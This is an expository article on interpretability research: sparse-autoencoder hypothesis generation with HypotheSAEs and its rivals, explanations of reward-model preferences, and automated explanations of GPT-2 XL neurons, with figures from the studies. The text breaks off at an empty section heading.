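The headlines come from Upworthy, a website that showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same article. Each example pairs an article's most and least clicked headlines, and the task is to pick the one that got more clicks. The training data were 8,800 of these pairs, 200,000 Yelp restaurant reviews, and 114,000 excerpts from speeches in the 2005–2007 Congress. Movva and colleagues set aside thousands of other examples of each kind for testing.

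HypotheSAEs has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings, without using the outcomes. The one for reviews has 1,024 features, of which at most 32 are active in any review.
2. Select features that predict the outcome. A lasso, which is a linear model with a penalty on its weights, sets most weights to exactly zero. The program adjusts the penalty until 20 features remain.
3. Describe each remaining feature. GPT-4o receives ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and names a concept that only the first ten contain. It makes three attempts, and the program keeps the one that best separates 100 other strongly activating texts from 100 weakly activating ones.

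The final test uses only the descriptions. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, reads each new text and marks which of the 20 descriptions apply, and a regression predicts the outcome from those marks. Even a predictive feature therefore scores badly if its description is bad.

BERTopic, which clusters texts into topics, doesn't normally predict anything. To compare it fairly, Movva and colleagues used the same kind of lasso to choose 20 topics and asked a language model to label each one from sample texts and top words. They also tried six minimum cluster sizes, from 10 to 500 texts, and kept the one that predicted best on validation data. The default of 10 often gave topics that were too narrow. GPT-4o-mini then applied the labels to new texts, so BERTopic's scores, too, measure how well its written labels predict, not the clusters themselves.

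The autoencoder still had one advantage over BERTopic, which gives each excerpt at most one topic. For speeches, the lasso could choose from 4,096 autoencoder features, several of which could be active in the same excerpt.

The study included two more elaborate rival methods. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome, has a language model name the network's units, and keeps a name only if it improves the predictions. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples, asks it for hypotheses, and uses the examples those hypotheses predict incorrectly to prompt new ones. Both methods need a language model to check hypotheses against every training text, so Movva and colleagues limited them to 20,000 texts. HypoGeniC also used GPT-4o-mini to write its hypotheses, while the other methods used GPT-4o, which may have hurt HypoGeniC's results.

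### How far behind the topic model was

| Method | Headlines (AUC) | Reviews (R²) | Speeches (AUC) | Significant hypotheses, of 60 | Cost and time on speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 45 | $1.29, 18 minutes |
| BERTopic | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 23 | $0.19, 3 minutes |
| NLParam | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 24 | $69.92, 15 hours |
| HypoGeniC | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 20 | $11.02, 10 hours |

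BERTopic, a topic model, came closest to HypotheSAEs on reviews, where it achieved 86 percent of HypotheSAEs' improvement over guessing. The figure was about two-thirds on speeches and a little over 60 percent on headlines.

The count of significant hypotheses makes the gap look larger. A hypothesis counts if it still helps to predict the outcome in a regression that includes the other 19, with a threshold of p < 0.0025 to allow for the number of tests. With thousands of test examples, very small effects can pass. One of HypotheSAEs' significant hypotheses about speeches, "discusses economic growth or growth rates," has an AUC of 0.50 on its own. Hypotheses can also pass despite overlapping in meaning. At least five of the 15 that passed for reviews are complaints about staff.

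HypoGeniC scores highest on reviews, but its best hypotheses include "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience." That predicts a low rating very well, but a restaurant owner would learn nothing from it. HypotheSAEs' list at least includes specific problems such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

Most of the extra cost over BERTopic is optional. When Movva and colleagues used GPT-4o's first description of each feature instead of choosing the best of three, the cost on speeches fell to $0.15. The AUC stayed at 0.70, and 14 hypotheses were significant instead of 15.

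They also compared their method with the much older approach of counting phrases. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy had published 300 two- and three-word phrases that mark Republican or Democratic speech. Counts of these phrases gave an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.74. Of the 33, 28 remained significant alongside the phrase counts. Part of the gain is that the hypotheses are easier to interpret. For example, the phrase "oil companies" marks Democratic speech, but the matching hypothesis adds that the speaker is criticising the companies. The phrase list was fixed in advance, though, so the comparison doesn't show how well a word-count model fitted to the same speeches would do.

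### Headlines that share a subject

BERTopic did worst on headlines, where only one of its 20 hypotheses was significant. The task's design probably explains much of this. The prediction depends on the difference between two headlines, but both advertise the same article, so they will often belong to the same topic. If two headlines for an article about school meals both fall under education, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0, whichever headline won.

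Subject can still help predict clicks when only one of the two headlines mentions it. HypotheSAEs found that mentions of politics or the environment go with fewer clicks. But many of its other hypotheses concern presentation, including surprise, embarrassment, superlatives and questions to the reader. Dividing the articles into more topics would not capture these features. A few plain descriptions of style predict clicks better than BERTopic, whose score of 0.62 might on its own have led someone to conclude that clicks are mostly noise.

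*Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) reports a similar pattern for topic models built on autoencoder features instead of word counts. These models performed about as well as ordinary topic models on standard benchmarks and significantly better on short or abstract texts.

The gap can almost close when the answer is itself a topic. Movva and colleagues tested this with a positive control, in which researchers plant a known explanation to see whether a method finds it. They took US Congress bills that people had already sorted by subject, and labelled a bill "yes" if it belonged to any of the five most common subjects. Each method then had to recover the five subjects from the labels. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of texts matching a description that belong to the subject) with recall (the share of texts on the subject that match the description).

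BERTopic's F1 on the bills was 0.65, against 0.67 for HypotheSAEs. When GPT-4o judged whether the descriptions meant the same as the true subjects, BERTopic scored 0.88 and HypotheSAEs 0.78. BERTopic did worse than HypotheSAEs on a test with five Wikipedia categories, with an F1 of 0.48 against 0.58, because it produced several topics about state highways and missed the category for battles. NLParam and HypoGeniC scored no higher than 0.32 on any of these tests, so BERTopic clearly beat both, although they cost far more to run.

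HypotheSAEs had some advantage here. Movva and colleagues chose which texts to show GPT-4o so that, on Wikipedia, the descriptions would be about as specific as the true categories. They compare this to choosing BERTopic's cluster size, but they chose that size by predictive performance, without considering how specific the answers should be.

### How much a description can lose

HypotheSAEs selects features by how well they predict, then relies on the descriptions to predict equally well. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much can go wrong in between. For an outcome between 0 and 1, they define a feature's predictive power as the difference between the average outcome when the feature is active and when it is inactive. A description's power is the same difference between texts that match it and texts that don't. Then

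description's power ≥ feature's power − infidelity

infidelity = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the share of texts where the feature is inactive and the share that don't match the description)

Here precision is the share of matching texts that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating texts that match.

Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 1,000 speeches. Republicans gave 70 of those 100 speeches and 360 of the other 900, so the feature's power is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. A description matches 100 speeches, 90 of which activate the feature. Its precision and recall are both 0.9, and its infidelity is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, so its power must be at least 0.30 − 0.11 = 0.19.

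The worst case reaches this limit exactly. If the ten missed speeches are all Republican and the ten wrongly included ones are all Democratic, Republicans gave 60 of the 100 matching speeches and 370 of the other 900. The difference is 0.60 − 0.41, or 0.19. The errors lower the first average by 0.10 and raise the second by only about 0.01, because ten speeches are a smaller share of 900 than of 100. The general proof bounds these two changes separately and adds them.

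With precision and recall of 0.6, the infidelity rises to 0.44 and the guarantee no longer holds. In the worst case, Republicans gave only 30 of the 100 matching speeches and 400 of the other 900, so the description would point to the wrong party even though the feature is informative. The guarantee is also weak for effects of realistic size. The significant descriptions on headlines had powers between 0.09 and 0.26, and a modest infidelity could eliminate most of them.

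A feature may still be informative even if its description predicts badly. Movva and colleagues point out that a description can have low fidelity either because no faithful description of the feature exists or because the explainer failed to find one.

Movva and colleagues tested how much depends on finding a good description. For each of 20 features selected on the reviews, GPT-4o wrote ten descriptions, using different sample texts each time. GPT-4o-mini applied each description to 100 texts that activated the feature strongly and 100 that activated it weakly, and an F1 score measured how well the description separated the two groups. The median feature's best description scored 0.79 and its worst 0.53. They then used the 20 best descriptions and the 20 worst to predict the ratings of 10,000 new reviews. The best set reached an R² of 0.76 and the worst 0.61.

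One feature's best description, about disputes over billing or refunds, has an R² of 0.10 on its own. The same feature's worst description, about the restaurant trying to respond to a problem or complaint, has an R² of 0.003, so anyone who saw only that description would have discarded the feature.

The features, the data and the language model were the same for both sets, so all of the 0.15 gap is due to the wording of the descriptions. That gap is larger than the one between HypotheSAEs and BERTopic on the same reviews, and the worst set scores below BERTopic's 0.65. However, drawing the worst of ten descriptions for all 20 features is extremely unlikely. A typical single attempt had an F1 only 0.04 below the best of three.

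Small changes to the prompt also affected the descriptions. Giving GPT-4o a ranked list of texts with their activation levels, instead of two separate groups, lowered F1 by 0.06. Halving the number of sample texts lowered F1 by 0.03, and raising the number from 20 to 50 made no difference.

HypotheSAEs is harder to repeat exactly than a topic model with a fixed seed. Movva, Peng and colleagues warn in *HypotheSAEs*, the documentation for their public code, that a second run will probably produce slightly different wording in the descriptions. The default language models have changed since the study, and the documentation gives two different default methods for selecting features. A notebook does reproduce the original experiments.

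### Where the signal gets lost

The final score doesn't show which step went wrong, so Movva and colleagues also measured how well they could predict the outcome from the full embeddings, from all the autoencoder's features, from the 20 selected features, and from the 20 descriptions. Prediction worsened most at a different step for each dataset.

On headlines, the largest drop in AUC, 0.08, came from the first step, which replaced the embeddings with autoencoder features. Much of the signal was therefore lost before GPT-4o wrote any descriptions, and better descriptions could not recover it. A larger autoencoder didn't help, perhaps because about 14,000 headlines were too few to train it.

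On reviews, most of the signal survived until the last step, where R² fell by 0.06. GPT-4o's descriptions may have been inaccurate, or GPT-4o-mini may have applied them badly. Yes-or-no marks also discard the strength of a feature, so a mildly annoyed review and a furious one can get the same marks. Knowing that the loss occurred at this step doesn't show which of these caused it.

On speeches, the only loss came from keeping 20 of the 4,096 features, since the descriptions predicted party as well as the features they described. The explanation was mainly too short, and the larger run supports this reading because it found 33 significant hypotheses.

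These measurements treat the performance of a linear model on the embeddings as the upper limit. If the embeddings omit information, or contain it in a form that a linear model can't use, the measurements don't record a loss at any stage. Before running HypotheSAEs, the documentation recommends fitting a simple regression from the embeddings to the outcome and testing it on new texts. If the regression doesn't predict the outcome at all, HypotheSAEs probably won't find any signal either. That result wouldn't show whether the outcome is noise or the embeddings are unsuitable.

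### Later comparisons

The methods ranked differently in a later test. Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, reran HypotheSAEs and HypoGeniC on ten tasks to compare them with their own method, ExperiGen. When GPT-4o made the final predictions, HypotheSAEs was less accurate than HypoGeniC on eight tasks, equal on one, and more accurate only on congressional speeches. On headlines, HypotheSAEs was right 61.9 percent of the time, compared with 68.2 percent for GPT-4o reasoning about the two headlines without any hypotheses.

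Several differences in the setup may explain the reversal. Five of the tasks, including headlines, had fewer than 1,000 examples, very few for training an autoencoder, while the speeches had 40,000. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the hypotheses for both methods. One of the two scoring procedures gave the language model the text itself along with a few hypotheses, so the model's own judgment could contribute to the score. The comparison left out BERTopic.

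Sengupta and colleagues also found a serious flaw in one of HypotheSAEs' findings. Among its significant hypotheses, the strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent." This is a procedural phrase used mainly by the majority party, and 95 percent of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the phrase was a sign of a Democratic speaker. BERTopic's results had the same flaw, since its two strongest Republican topics were Senate procedure and requests for unanimous consent. Testing on new speeches did not reveal the problem because those speeches came from the same period.

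ExperiGen detected it by having one language model propose a hypothesis and another test that hypothesis while controlling for other variables, such as the session. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) kept HypotheSAEs but changed how it selects features. They built pairs of artificial collections of bills with known differences in both economic and social policy, and scored each method on whether it found the differences in social policy.

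The ordinary lasso had an F1 of 0.39 when the two kinds of bill were equally common. When social bills made up a small part of one collection, its F1 fell to 0.23, no better than descriptions of randomly chosen texts. The describing model scored about 0.7 when it received examples of the right differences. Xu and colleagues then subtracted each subject's average before selecting features and gave rare subjects more weight, which raised F1 to between 0.53 and 0.61. They kept the same autoencoder and describing model, so the selection step had caused much of the failure. The lasso was also at a disadvantage because it had no information about which differences the researchers wanted.

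Other researchers have used autoencoder features to describe collections of text more broadly. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the HypotheSAEs approach to find linguistic cues of AI-written text, and reports that the cues make strong classifiers. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their autoencoder method found the combinations, while a language model that read the texts directly found them only some of the time and gave different answers when the texts were shuffled.

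The advantage over simpler methods was much less clear in a study of job advertisements. In *Beyond Job Titles*, Cao, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-6 Luna how data scientists' jobs differ from those of data analysts and machine learning engineers. They gave it the same advertisements with cluster labels, with autoencoder features, or as text alone. It proposed 20 differences with cluster labels, 26 with autoencoder features and 22 with text alone.

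A second model checked the proposals against advertisements from other companies. Using the definition from the clusters, it found mentions of developing machine learning models in 60 of 98 data science advertisements and 7 of 98 data analyst advertisements. With the autoencoder's definition, the counts were 48 and 5. Both methods therefore found the same main contrast.

Generating the hypotheses for all 86 comparisons of these jobs, including those between months, cost $17.50 with autoencoder features, $0.28 with clusters and $0.31 with text alone. Cao and colleagues conclude that their results do not show that the autoencoder is generally better, since GPT-6 Luna found several of the broad differences just by reading the advertisements.

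## Human preferences and reward models

Companies that build chatbots need to know which answers people prefer, but they can't ask a person about every answer. They therefore train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a person chose. The standard Bradley–Terry formula turns two rewards into a prediction:

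chance that a person prefers answer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, so a quirk in the reward model's scoring can consistently affect the chatbot's answers.

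A reward model's scores explain very little about why it prefers one response to another. A single score means nothing on its own, because the prediction depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73 percent chance that a person will prefer the higher-scored response as scores of 2 and 1. That difference of 1 could come from accuracy, politeness, length, bullet points or any mixture of them. The training data rarely help, because most record only which response people chose, not why.

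### Thirty-two ways for answers to differ

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, adapted HypotheSAEs to seven datasets of such choices. For each dataset, they subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. Each autoencoder has only 32 features, and about four are active for a typical pair. A language model described each feature after reading five pairs that activated it strongly.

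Logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum, was used to find which features people favour. It used a feature and the difference in word count between two answers to predict which answer a person chose. People often choose the longer answer, so without the word count, any feature common in long answers could look like a preference.

On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowers an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and headings, lists and bold type raise it by 19. Flippant jokes help on Reddit and hurt in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In another dataset, Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points. The pattern is real, but a reader who saw only its description could easily mistake it for opposition to environmentalism. Most of the annotators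 described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts.

To measure how much the features capture, Movva and colleagues predicted the choices from the features together. For a ceiling, they fine-tuned a reward model, which means they trained an existing language model further on the same kind of data. Over five datasets, the features had an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. With guessing (0.5) as the floor, the share of signal is

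(0.672 − 0.5) / (0.766 − 0.5) = 0.172 / 0.266, or about 65 percent

The paper reports 67 percent because it calculates a share for each dataset and then averages the five shares.

| Dataset | Features (AUC) | Embeddings (AUC) | Reward model (AUC) | Features' share of signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
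| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

Averaging the shares counts every dataset equally, while dividing the averages gives more weight to datasets where the reward model beats guessing by the most. One of these is HH-RLHF, where the features do worst. The difference between 65 and 67 percent matters much less than the range from 30 to 93 percent.

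Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they preferred an answer. As a separate check, a language model judged whether the annotator's explanation matched any of the four active features for 5,000 pairs. It found a match 60.4 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for four randomly chosen inactive features. The high match rate for inactive features suggests that many features are broad enough to match by chance. An active feature also describes how the two answers differ, so it can match a sensible explanation even if it had no effect on the choice.

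### Where the missing third goes

Most of the gap between the features and the reward model comes from the embeddings. A regression on the full embeddings has an average AUC of 0.703, so 0.063 of the 0.094 gap is present before the autoencoder is used. Averaged over the datasets, the embeddings achieve 77 percent of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and the features achieve 84 percent of the embeddings' improvement.

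Part of the reason may be that the embeddings cover only the answers. An embedding of the answer alone may not distinguish refusing to give a bomb recipe, which is good, from refusing to give a soup recipe, which is bad. Adding the prompt's embedding to a linear model hardly helps, since both answers have the same prompt. The model needs terms that combine prompt and answer. When Movva and colleagues added such terms, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, closing about a fifth of the gap to the reward model's AUC.

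The autoencoder loses the other 0.03. The AUC did not improve when Movva and colleagues raised the number of features from 32 to as many as 128. One possible reason is that the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the differences between answers, whether or not people care about them. A small difference may decide many choices but contribute little to the reconstruction.

The AUC of 0.672 comes from the features' numerical values, so the missing third does not include what is lost when the features are described in words. Movva and colleagues tested the descriptions by having a language model judge which answer in a pair fitted each description better. On average, these judgments had a correlation of only 0.33 with the feature's values, and about 20 of the 32 descriptions in each dataset passed a significance test. The judgments record only which answer fits better, not by how much, so even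 a good description could not reach a correlation of 1. Still, a person who had only the descriptions would probably predict the choices less well than 67 percent suggests.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, started with descriptions instead. A language model proposed reasons for choosing each option, condensed them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and scored the options on each dimension. The researchers then looked for matching directions in the embeddings. These directions covered 14 to 17 percent of the variation among moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6 percent among chatbot answers. Much of the variation may not affect anyone's choice, so the 6 percent figure doesn't mean that 94 percent of the preference signal is missing. But the lower figure does suggest that chatbot answers are unusually hard to cover with a short list of named dimensions.

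### Scoring written principles on their own

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, measured how well written descriptions predict choices. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse problem is to recover a constitution from the judgments. A language model first proposes principles that would explain each choice. The program then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and tests these on the data. It retains the principles with the most correct predictions minus incorrect ones. A language model then judges new pairs of answers using only the resulting constitution.

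The score is hard to interpret when the language model's choices already match people's preferences. On the original human choices in the AlpacaEval dataset, GPT-4o agreed strongly with people without a constitution, and adding one did not improve the agreement. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels. GPT-4o then agreed with 27 percent of them without a constitution and 66 percent with one. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so the result depends on the model applying the principles as well as on the principles themselves.

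Findeis and colleagues also ran positive controls, in which they planted a rule such as preferring cats to dogs, and the program often recovered something close to it. They warn that several constitutions may fit real choices equally well and that none proves what the annotators were thinking.

Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder method with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. In regressions that included only one method's features, 43 of the 50 autoencoder features and 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI significantly predicted choices. In a joint regression with both sets, the counts fell to 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena and tended to find broader principles. However, the number of significant features doesn't measure how much of the signal each method captured.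 The comparison was also uneven, because a language model had to apply the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI to each pair, which adds errors that the autoencoder's numerical values avoid.

### How high the ceiling is

The fine-tuned reward model's accuracy is only an estimate of the best accuracy possible. Movva and colleagues used a model with 3 billion parameters, and one with 8 billion was barely more accurate on Community Alignment (68.7 percent against 68.6). *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, likewise found no consistent gain from size on subjective preferences. But *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), using a method that also learns about individual users, found that larger models and more data improved predictions on PRISM.

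A fine-tuned model can also miss signal in the text it reads. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on HH-RLHF and got AUCs from 0.58 to 0.74. Adding four features (length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt) raised the best AUC to 0.84. All four can be calculated from the text, so the original model had missed information in it. Their data included questions that Movva and colleagues removed, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But if 0.84 were also the ceiling on the filtered data, the share for Movva and colleagues' features on HH-RLHF would fall from 30 to 26 percent.

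People's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. This puts the highest accuracy a predictor could reach on those comparisons between 68 and 80 percent, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across pairs. If people followed a stable preference 80 percent of the time on every pair, they would agree with themselves 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a perfect predictor would be right 80 percent of the time. If they were instead certain about 36 percent of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would also agree with themselves 68 percent of the time, but a perfect predictor would be right only 68 percent of the time. The small sample adds further uncertainty.

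The same study shows that a convenient ceiling can be misleading. On strong preferences, people agreed with themselves 73.9 percent of the time, and a model using about a dozen readable features was right 72.8 percent of the time. Ready-made reward models averaged 58.8 percent, partly because they had not been trained on these choices. Using their accuracy as the ceiling would have made the readable model appear to explain more than 100 percent of what could be explained.

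Another approach is to ask several people about the same pair. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs with five raters per pair, sets a ceiling of 0.741, the average share of raters who side with the majority. This figure is meant to measure how well one rater predicts the other four, but it is too high because the majority includes the rater's own vote. For example, when raters split 3–2, removing one majority rater leaves the other four tied 2–2.

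Software that flags suspicious labels is a poor substitute for asking people to label the data again. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used such software in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* to estimate that 39 percent of HH-RLHF's labels are noisy. If all of those were random errors, no model could match more than about 61 percent of the labels, yet Oprea and Bâra's best text-only model matched 72 percent. The software must have flagged many labels that follow a pattern it had not learned.

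Disagreement between people isn't always error. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, told its 3,603 annotators to rely solely on their own opinions. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of annotators in that dataset prefer paragraphs to lists, although most prefer lists. Fitting that one feature to each annotator raised the AUC by up to 1.1 percent, so the limit on predictive performance is higher when the predictor is given the annotator's identity.

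These results for the 32 features all concern subjective conversations. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness may decide those choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. That is reasonable for a study of taste, but developers also use reward models on mathematics. *WorldPM* found that larger models did improve on objective questions. The ceiling for those questions is probably higher, and 32 features of style and content would probably cover a smaller share of it.

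### Explaining the reward model itself

The 67 percent figure compares two predictors of human choices, so it measures how accurately they predict those choices, not how closely the features match the reward model. The features might predict the reward model better than they predict people, since a reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time.

Movva and colleagues have evidence that one feature affects reward models. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which people had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, reversed the labels, and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (guessing gives 25), and other scores stayed about the same. This shows that this preference in the data shaped what the model learned, but it doesn't explain the score of any particular answer.

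*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains individual scores and tests the explanations by editing the answers. A small language model, the explainer, is given a prompt, two answers and which one scored higher, and it proposes reasons such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity." Another language model adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. He, Wu and colleagues used the results to train the explainer to favour the kinds of explanation that pass.

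They tested it on three reward models, with three explanations for each of 300 new pairs. The best result on one reward model was that 48.4 percent of the explanations passed both edits, compared with 35.6 percent for GPT-4o and 32.3 percent for the same explainer before it learned from the edits. The best results on the other two were 41.4 and 45.3 percent. So even after training, more than half of the explanations failed at least one edit on each reward model.

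The 48.4 percent result is hard to judge without a null control. If arbitrary edits were equally likely to raise or lower a score, 25 percent of explanations would pass both tests by chance. The real chance rate could be higher, because almost any change might improve a bad answer or worsen a good one. He and colleagues did make random edits, but they rated only the quality of the editing and did not report how often the scores moved in the expected direction. Any change in the expected direction also counts, however small.

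An explanation of a reward model's preference can be correct even when the answer it prefers is wrong. In one example, the prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. One answer works through several steps and concludes that v is 24, and the other just states that v is 4. The reward model prefers the first, and the proposed explanation is that this answer provides a step-by-step solution. The explanation passes both editing tests. Adding steps to the short answer raises its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowers its score by 3.6.

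He and colleagues also report that a language model could use the explanations to identify the higher-scoring answer 82 to 92 percent of the time. This does not establish high fidelity, because the explainer had access to which answer had scored higher when it wrote the explanation. An explanation that cited an irrelevant difference, such as a mention of elephants, could pass the same test if only the higher-scoring answer mentioned them.

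For one reward model, He and colleagues condensed the explanations from 100 pairs into 15 general tendencies, including a friendly tone and a closing summary. A proper test of fidelity would be to mark new pairs for these tendencies, use them to predict which answer the reward model will score higher, and compare the results with a baseline that uses only length.

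## Single neurons in a language model, and whether the explainer was too weak

In 2023, OpenAI tried to explain GPT-2 XL, a language model it had released in 2019, one neuron at a time. As the model reads a text, each neuron computes a number, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, a much stronger model, to describe what makes each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons active. One description is "years, specifically four-digit years."

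Most of the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity badly. OpenAI published all of them with their scores, so other researchers could look for the cause. GPT-4 may have written poor descriptions, or used them poorly when it tested them. The descriptions may also have been too short, or many neurons may respond to several unrelated things, in which case no short description would fit.

### Describe, simulate, correlate

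Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, later reran the method on a sample of the neurons. It has three steps:

1. Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activations. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with a number beside every token, and ask for a short description.
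2. Give GPT-4 only the description and some new excerpts, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the description's score.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the tokens "in," "2000," "and" and "2001" are 0, 8, 0 and 0. Given the description "the year 2000," GPT-4 might predict 0, 4, 0 and 0. The score is 1, because correlation ignores scale. Given the description "years," it might predict 0, 4, 0 and 4, which lowers the score to 0.58.

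Squaring the score gives the share of the variation in activity that the predictions capture, after the best possible rescaling. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64 percent and a score of 0.15 to about 2 percent.

Neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random excerpts may contain nothing to predict. The published scores therefore come from ten excerpts per neuron, five with very high activations and five chosen at random.

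A good correlation doesn't show that the description captures what the neuron contributes to GPT-2 XL's output. For that, Bills and colleagues had a second score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, set out as a formula. In words, it is

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with the simulated activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

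Both changes are measured from the output with the real activations. The result is the share of the signal captured, where using the neuron's average scores zero. Calculating this for many neurons takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found was a reasonable substitute.

### Low scores and simple rules

In a summary of the work published under the same title, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. The average in layer 10, one of the model's 48 layers, was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht. Scores fell with depth. The best-described neurons were mostly in the early layers, and OpenAI says most of them were not very interesting.

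Bills and colleagues used a lookup table as a baseline. For each token, it predicts the neuron's average activation on that token. They also had GPT-4 write descriptions from the table's highest entries. A table works well for a neuron that is active on one word wherever it appears, but it can't represent context. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) mentions a neuron in GPT-2 XL that is active on "together" only after "get," while the table makes the same prediction for every "together." Comparing the two methods helped the researchers find neurons that depend on more than the current token, including some that respond to similes.

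Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested a cruder rule on 400 of the neurons, predicting 1 for every token in the five high-activation excerpts and 0 for every other token. The rule averaged 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, and beat GPT-4 on 287 neurons. It explains nothing, since it works only if the high-activation excerpts are already identified (OpenAI's files list them first). But 0.160 is a low score, because someone who could tell the active excerpts from the random ones, without knowing which words mattered, would have scored higher.

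### Better describers and better simulators

OpenAI found that stronger models wrote better descriptions and that people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did, which is evidence that GPT-4 was weak at this task. But people's descriptions also scored low, so GPT-4's weakness probably explains only part of the failure.

Lee and colleagues tested whether a different prompt would produce better explanations. The original prompt put a number beside every token, which made the text hard to follow. Their simplest alternative showed the plain excerpt followed by a list of the most active tokens. When GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, this change raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, all five prompts they tried scored between 0.119 and 0.124.

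So testing GPT-3.5 with only the original prompt would have underestimated it. With a readable prompt, it did as well as the stronger model, though neither scored above about 0.12. The describer was therefore probably not the main limit. Lee and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator throughout, because they couldn't get the necessary probabilities from GPT-4, and a weak simulator could have lowered both describers' scores.

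Five of the researchers also rated descriptions of neurons that had originally scored above 0.35. They gave GPT-4's descriptions an average of about 4.3 out of 5, but its descriptions of such neurons scored only about 0.22 in simulation. Either the simulation was poor even when the descriptions were good, or the raters were too generous to descriptions that fitted the most active examples.

Chen's study tested the simulator more directly. It kept GPT-4's descriptions and the same excerpts for the 400 neurons, but replaced GPT-4 as the simulator with Jev, a commercial model from 2026 that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The average rose from 0.160 to 0.197. In a null control with shuffled descriptions, Jev's average was 0.017, so the real descriptions do contain information about their neurons.

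About 0.027 of the 0.037 gain came from distinguishing active excerpts from inactive ones, and only 0.010 from finding the right tokens within an excerpt. Jev was no better than GPT-4 at ranking the tokens by activation. The choice of simulator can make a large difference in other settings. On descriptions of 49 sparse autoencoder features, Jev averaged 0.331 and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, averaged 0.194. But for GPT-2 XL's neurons, most of the failure remained after GPT-4 was replaced.

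### Longer or more careful descriptions

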